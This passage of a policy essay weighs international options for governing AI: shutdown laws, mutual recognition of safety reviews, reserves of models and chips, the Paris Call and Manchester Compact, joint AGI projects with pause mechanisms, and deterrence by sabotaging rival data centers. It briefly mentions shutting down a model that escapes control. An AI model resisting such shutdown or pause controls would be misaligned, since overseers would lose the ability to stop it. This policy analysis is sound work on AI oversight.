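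Ministers also need to know who relies on the system. A government could require the operator to keep a list of hospitals, emergency services and other essential users, and to warn them before a shutdown if time allows. That may not be enough to protect services abroad. If Homeland Security shut down an American model worldwide, a clinic in Denmark could lose it because of an incident in Ohio. The June order against Anthropic's models had this kind of effect without any kill-switch law. A fair law would limit each order to the places in danger, where technically possible, and require the government to inform affected states at once.

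A shutdown law that makes every operator build a quick way to stop its system also gives hackers something new to steal. The host state gains most from a shutdown switch that works on its own territory and that the operator's home government can't use.

### Accepting another state's review

Countries could share the cost of reviews by accepting one another's results. Rasser's proposal includes a path to mutual recognition among American allies, but those countries would first need comparable review agencies. The UN vehicle regulations, under which many countries accept foreign certificates for cars, offer a partial model. People would get a tested system sooner, and countries with few experts would not have to repeat reviews done elsewhere.

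If countries accept each other's approvals of an AI system, they risk all relying on the same mistake. Suppose a national review has a 60 percent chance of noticing a certain fault. If three countries each review the system independently, the chance that all of them miss the fault is about 6 percent. If two of them accept the third's approval instead, the chance is 40 percent. The real difference would probably be smaller, because reviewers in different countries tend to use similar tests.

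There is a precedent in aviation, where regulators around the world had relied heavily on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and many countries then grounded the plane before the United States did. The European regulator reviewed the plane itself before letting it fly again. By recognizing the American approval, other countries had repeated a mistake they might have noticed themselves, though recognition didn't cause the crashes.

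Allies could reduce this risk by dividing the tests among themselves instead of choosing one reviewer. Norway might test the cars on ice while the Netherlands tests them among cyclists, and each could send the others its raw results. But each country should probably assess for itself who could control the cars. An American agency can judge whether Waymo's cars brake in time, but it has little reason to worry that the American government could stop them.

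### Guaranteeing access after a withdrawal

The nuclear fuel trade offers a possible answer to the threat of withdrawal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fill the core of one large reactor. A member state can buy from the reserve if political events cut off its normal supply and it can't find another seller, as long as it meets the agency's conditions on inspections. Even if nobody ever uses the reserve, it makes a supplier's threat to stop deliveries less frightening.

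Nothing like this exists for AI, and the comparison is only an analogy. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, discuss an IAEA-style agency for AI, but that agency would inspect and control projects. An AI reserve would hold copies of a few leading models, and the chips to run them, in a country that the participants trust. If a model's home state cut off a hospital system abroad, the reserve would run the model for it until the hospital found a replacement.

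AI is a harder case than uranium in some ways. Unlike stored fuel, which stays usable for several years, a stored model soon becomes outdated and may contain flaws that attackers have learned to exploit. A stolen model can also be copied without limit, unlike a stolen batch of uranium, so developers would be reluctant to hand theirs over. The developer's home state would also have to permit the export, so a government planning to use withdrawal as a threat would be unlikely to join.

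The size of the reserve needed depends on how many countries lose access at once. Suppose ten countries would each need 1,000 chips to keep their essential services going. If home states cut off only one or two countries at a time, a shared reserve of 2,000 chips would be enough. If one order cuts off the whole world, as in June 2026, all ten countries would need the reserve at once, and it would have to hold 10,000. A small reserve would therefore protect a country singled out for withdrawal but would be too small for a general shutdown.

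A stored driving model would help a robotaxi fleet less, because the fleet also needs maps, maintenance and remote staff. The host state could ask the operator to deposit a complete set of software, keys and instructions with a trusted third party, which would release them if the operator left. The fleet might then run for several months while the country brought back its buses. A treaty could also require a period of notice before any withdrawal. A determined government could break that promise, but it would have to do so openly and might lose other customers as a result.

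### What the Paris Call and the Manchester Compact commit anyone to

On November 9, 2026, France hosted the signing of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). It concerns frontier models, the most advanced general AI models, and says that no state, company or international organization can manage all the models' risks alone.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories promise to develop a common way of evaluating AI models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose known risks, support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and have ways of shutting down the models they control, even during training. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

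Accounts of who signed the Paris Call differ. The Dutch government lists nine states, including Japan and Britain, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six states and ten companies. The official list is more likely to be right about the states. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is weak, and the text supports the complaint, since it sets no common limit on risk and no penalty. The signatories commit to sharing information about incidents and to early warning systems, but they set no deadline for reports and leave open "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". For a host state, the larger gap is that the Paris Call doesn't promise continued access or a warning before withdrawal. The shutdown commitment may make people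 safer from a model that escapes control, but the developer still controls the shutdown. None of the Chinese companies that supply Europe's robotaxis appears on either list.

The most useful promise for small states is probably the shared collection of test results. Sierra Leone's government signed, so a ministry there could see what British testers found without paying for the tests. If the format is really standard, the results could also become a basis for mutual recognition.

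The Manchester Compact is less advanced, since no one has agreed to it yet. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that he would seek it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to notice when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check them, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

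Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. That will be difficult, given that neither signed the milder Paris text. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law. If the talks take years, British people could spend that time without either an agreement or a dedicated law.

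Some of Burnham's other announcements could have practical effects sooner. He offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which might let a small state check a foreign model it couldn't test alone. Parliament can also pass a separate cybersecurity bill without agreement from other countries. The bill would bring data centers under stricter rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

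### Running one system together

States could go beyond coordinating their laws and own the system jointly. The usual historical model is Intelsat, which a group of countries founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The better-known comparisons are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought prefers Intelsat because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, as they did satellites.

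A more detailed proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, proposes a project designed to have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least in practice, and to prevent the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found it and vote in proportion to their investment, with the United States holding 52 percent of the votes. The monopoly is meant to let the members slow down and make the technology safe without losing a race. Its author acknowledges not being confident in every detail.

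With 52 percent, the United States could win any vote that needed a simple majority. If a decision needed two-thirds, it would also have to persuade partners with about 15 percent. No rule based on these shares would let the others outvote it. It therefore matters whether service continues or stops when members disagree. If withdrawing service from a country needs a two-thirds vote, the United States can't do it alone. But if service continues only when members renew it by such a vote, the United States can end it by refusing. A state joining the project should insist that service continue unless two-thirds vote to stop it.

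Joint control could also make the system harder to steal. Suppose five states each hold a signing key and at least three must sign each update. If each key has an independent 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that thieves get at least three is about 1 in 100,000. But a faulty update that all the signatories consider safe would still reach every copy. A monopoly makes such a fault worse because people have no competing system to turn to.

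*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to catch such problems early. It assumes that the US government runs the project alone, but takes no position on whether it should. Technical staff as well as leaders could pause the work in an emergency. Development would also stop at set checkpoints until the project had shown that continuing was safe. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block the training of a new model, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage.

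Warnings would also need to travel quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A joint project would have to warn many governments, which might disagree about whether to stop. It would be safer to let any one of several members order a short pause but require more members to agree before restarting an unsafe model. The pause would have to cover only development, since otherwise a single member could use it to cut off everyone's services.

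These features reduce the chance of a disaster, but they don't create a second system to use if the first one fails. States could instead run a system jointly and allow competitors, which would leave them less exposed to a single fault, but the project would lose much of its power to slow a race. Supporters and opponents of a monopoly disagree mainly about whether a single fault or a race is the greater danger. Robotaxis and earthquake warnings involve no comparable race, so the case for a monopoly in those areas is weak.

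The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's older proposal for an "AI Nanny" goes much further. A system somewhat more intelligent than people would keep the world under control while humanity worked out how to build more powerful AI safely. It would be connected to worldwide surveillance and command a huge number of robots. According to Turchin and colleagues, Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the problems it was supposed to give people time to solve.

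Turchin and colleagues add that the Nanny may need a world government, which is unlikely to appear peacefully under present conditions, though they can imagine countries giving up their sovereignty after an AI disaster. Such a system might protect people from war and dangerous AI, but it would also watch them everywhere. Hobbes's bargain would then cover the whole world, so people would have no other state to compare theirs with, or to flee to if the system or its controllers mistreated them.

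### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose a single country's pursuit of a monopoly. They argue that China would try to stop the United States from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task. The United States could use it to dominate China, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Both possibilities would give China a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one.

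Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could spy on the project, then secretly spoil its training. If that failed, it could openly attack the data center's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data center. They think this threat already exists, because large data centers are hard to hide and can't be defended against the fastest missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. States expecting sabotage would hesitate to race for dominance.

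The strategy recommends that rivals keep the threat from leading to war by making clear how they would respond to different provocations, building large data centers far from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. It also mentions joint off-switches, which would let several states stop a project together.

Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but a run that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that trains a chatbot. Suppose spies watch 100 large projects, two of which are bids for dominance. If the spies recognize 90 percent of the dangerous projects but wrongly suspect 10 percent of the harmless ones, they will suspect about 12 projects, about ten of them harmless. If inspections mean that only 1 percent of the harmless projects are wrongly suspected, the spies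 will suspect about three projects, about one of them harmless.

The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, so each side can wait to see whether the other attacks. Sabotage has to come before the dangerous AI is finished, which rewards the side that acts early on uncertain evidence. The victim might respond by attacking something else, and it could also divide its next project among many hidden sites. Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that a great power wouldn't tolerate a rival's attempt at total dominance, but that doesn't make the resulting standoff stable.

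Deterrence leaves several independent systems in the world, so one mistake is less likely to stop everything than it would be with a joint system. But deterrence protects people only if the threats work, and an attack on a data center could end services unrelated to the dispute. Denmark, for example, could not make or prevent such threats, but its hospitals might rely on a model running in a data center that one of the rival states attacks.
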